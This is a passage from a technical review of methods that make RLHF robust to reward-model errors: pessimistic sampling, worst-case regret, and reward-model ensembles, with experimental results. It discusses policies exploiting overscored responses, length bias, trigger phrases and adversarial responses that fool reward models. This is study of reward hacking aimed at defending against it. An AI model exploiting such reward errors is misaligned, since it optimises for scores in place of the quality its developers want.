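1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and find the λ for which their average weight is 1.
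2. Draw N further responses and go through them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first response accepted. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Drawing more samples makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't make the selection more extreme, which depends only on τ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 1/τ samples are enough, ignoring a logarithmic factor, or about 20 when τ is 0.05. Similar sampling with a KL penalty could require hundreds of millions of samples, because the penalty makes the weights exponential.

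The guarantee follows from the inequalities above. The better policy's responses may be underscored by at most δ√C on average, and its penalty is at most τC/2. The chosen policy's own responses may be overscored by δ times the square root of its own coefficient. However large that coefficient is, this error exceeds the policy's own penalty by at most δ²/(2τ). The shortfall is therefore at most

δ√C + τC/2 + δ²/(2τ).

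With τ = δ/√C, the total is 2δ√C, which has the same order as the limit for any method. Sampling adds a constant factor. The best τ depends on C and δ, which developers don't know, but a poor choice doesn't get worse as they draw more samples. The true reward can still decline with N if it starts above the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini with a budget of 8,192 responses per problem. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models for this task, best-of-N did as well or slightly better (12.1% and 13.1%, against 12.0% and 12.4%). Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the team chose the best τ for it but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

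Huang and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the small gains. When answers are either right or wrong, the best policy can give all the right answers in their original proportions. Its ratios are then the same for every right answer, so best-of-N is already nearly optimal. The advantage may be larger when some right answers are much better than others, but Huang and colleagues leave that to future work.

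### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues study an uncertainty set based on Wasserstein distance. Different users may value the same response differently, so they consider distributions over reward functions, and the set contains every distribution within a distance δ of the learned reward model. A policy's average reward depends only on the mean reward of each response, so the set reduces to a norm ball. In the version they use for training, the absolute errors for all possible responses to a prompt can total at most δ.

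The standard robust method maximizes the worst-case value, the lowest average reward that any function in the set gives the policy. The worst function spends the whole budget on the response that the policy gives most often, so

worst-case value = average proxy reward − δ × largest probability.

The alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret, which compares the chosen policy with the best policy for each reward function in the set. The opponent again needs to change only one response. For the summed-error norm, Wang and colleagues prove that

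worst-case regret = δ + largest value of (score − δ × probability) − average proxy reward.

The opponent raises the reward of the response with the largest value of score − δ × probability, which is one that scores well but that the policy gives too rarely. The policy can counter this by giving such responses more often.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ is 1:

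| Probabilities of the three responses | Average proxy reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.88 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Maximizing the worst-case value gives the top two responses equal shares, even though one scores higher, while minimizing the worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring one 75% and the other 25%. At those shares, score − δ × probability is 1.25 for both responses, and the opponent gains equally by raising the reward of either. In general, minimizing the worst-case regret gives the lower-scoring responses just enough probability to bring this quantity down to a common level, and gives the rest to the top response.

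The difference grows with the budget. At δ = 4, the value method maximizes the worst-case value by giving each response a third of the probability, including the one that scores 0, while the regret method gives them 54%, 42% and 4%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, the regret method earns at least as much true reward as the value method. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top response would be better than either. The regret method's advantage in the theorem comes from staying closer to the ordinary choice, not from correcting errors.

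A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the training method works with groups of 16 sampled responses. It adds a bonus to the proxy reward of each response before GRPO computes the advantages. The bonus is larger for responses with high scores and low probabilities. The budget grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy, since errors probably increase as the policy moves away from familiar responses.

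Wang and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen policy with 500 million parameters, without a KL penalty. A larger reward model served as the gold standard and agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs. Rewards are improvements over the initial policy, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
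| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result of worst-case value to excessive caution. The method's penalty depends only on the largest probability, so it spreads the policy over many responses without regard to their ranking. This can't be the whole explanation, because an overly cautious policy should have a low proxy reward. At its peak, the value method had almost the same proxy reward and KL divergence as the regret method but only about half the gold reward. The proxy reward seems to have overestimated the quality of its responses more. This may be because the penalty shifts the policy from common responses to unusual ones, on which a reward model has had less training.

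The case for regret is not strong either. A simpler version that gives the whole bonus to one response in each group scored 1.17, lower than ordinary GRPO, so the full version's advantage depends on how it spreads the bonus and adjusts the budget. The gold standard was another reward model and may share some of the proxy's biases.

The set doesn't fit the errors that researchers have measured. A length bias affects almost every possible response, and a trigger phrase can appear in a vast number of them, so the absolute errors from either add up to an enormous total. A δ large enough to include these errors would make both methods choose nearly at random. With a smaller δ, the regret method still favours the highest proxy reward, and an overscored response that the policy has just discovered gets an extra bonus for being rare.

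Other methods called distributionally robust don't protect against errors in the reward. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) lets the opponent reweight segments of the sampled responses, so that training concentrates on those with the highest loss. This prepares the policy for unfamiliar prompts, and it raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.4 points over the same training without reweighting. But the method takes the rewards as given. A segment that wrongly gets a low reward has a high loss and receives more weight, whereas a robust estimate would reduce the influence of such an outlier.

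### Ensembles as uncertainty sets

An ensemble replaces a mathematical set of possible rewards with a few reward models trained on the same task. Developers combine the models' scores for each response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three rules for doing this: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that all three follow from one formula.

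They treat the reward of each response as uncertain, with a probability distribution that the ensemble's scores approximate. An opponent may replace this distribution with a worse one but pays τ times the KL divergence between them. The lowest total, counting the payment, is the effective reward:

effective reward = −τ × log(average of exp(−r/τ)).

When τ is very large, the penalty on changes is too high for the opponent to make any, and the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the formula gives the minimum. If the distribution is normal, the effective reward is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. By default, Hahami and colleagues use the same τ as in the KL penalty on the policy, though the two can differ.

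Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.6:

| τ | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −14.60 |

The two formulas agree when there is little pessimism. But at a τ of 0.05, the variance penalty puts the response more than 13 points below the lowest score any of the models gave it, so a strong variance penalty makes sense only if the scores are close to normal. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

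Uncertainty can also be treated optimistically. Hahami and colleagues start from a Bayesian view of reinforcement learning and derive the same formula without its two minus signs. This version raises the reward of uncertain responses. The scores alone don't determine which version is right. Pessimism makes sense because optimizing a policy for high scores will turn up overscored responses more often than random sampling would.

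Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that taking the minimum tends to produce policies that are mediocre everywhere and depends too much on the choice of ensemble members. They instead use a weighted average of the minimum and a nominal score. Their reward model has one shared network with five output heads, each giving a mean and a standard deviation. The nominal score comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation.

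An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with a weight of 40% on the nominal score was more accurate than one trained on the nominal score alone, by an average of 1.0 point across a range of benchmarks after 200 training steps and 2.4 points after 800. Training on the minimum gave better results than training on the maximum in 12 of 16 benchmarks. The policy trained on the minimum improved more slowly at first on some tasks, but the one trained on the maximum later got worse.

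Yan and colleagues also replaced the heads' scores with random numbers. Nearly all results declined, but they declined less when training used the minimum of the five numbers than when it used a single one. They explain that the minimum varies less. For normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum of five has a standard deviation of 0.67, but the mean of five has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so lower variability is not a reason to prefer the minimum to the mean. The minimum is better justified as a guard against systematic overscoring, because one accurate head is enough to lower the score.

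An ensemble can correct its members' errors only if those errors differ. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an independent part, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single model's error then has a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging five models reduces it to 0.55, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance doesn't correct the shared part either, because the models don't disagree about it. Hahami and colleagues cite findings by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensemble members can share failure modes and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the members are too few or too similar.

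Reward models share errors, such as the preference for confident wording. Heads on a single network, as in the method of Yan and colleagues, probably share even more errors. Ensembles are better suited to triggers that affect only one model. The adversarial responses that Bukharin and colleagues found for one large reward model rarely fooled the others, so an ensemble of those models would have disagreed about them.

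The members of an ensemble can also be weaker than a single reward model. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, both ensembles did worse than GRPO with a single reward model, but they consisted of five small networks, some much smaller than the single model. The result doesn't show how an ensemble of equally strong models would have done.
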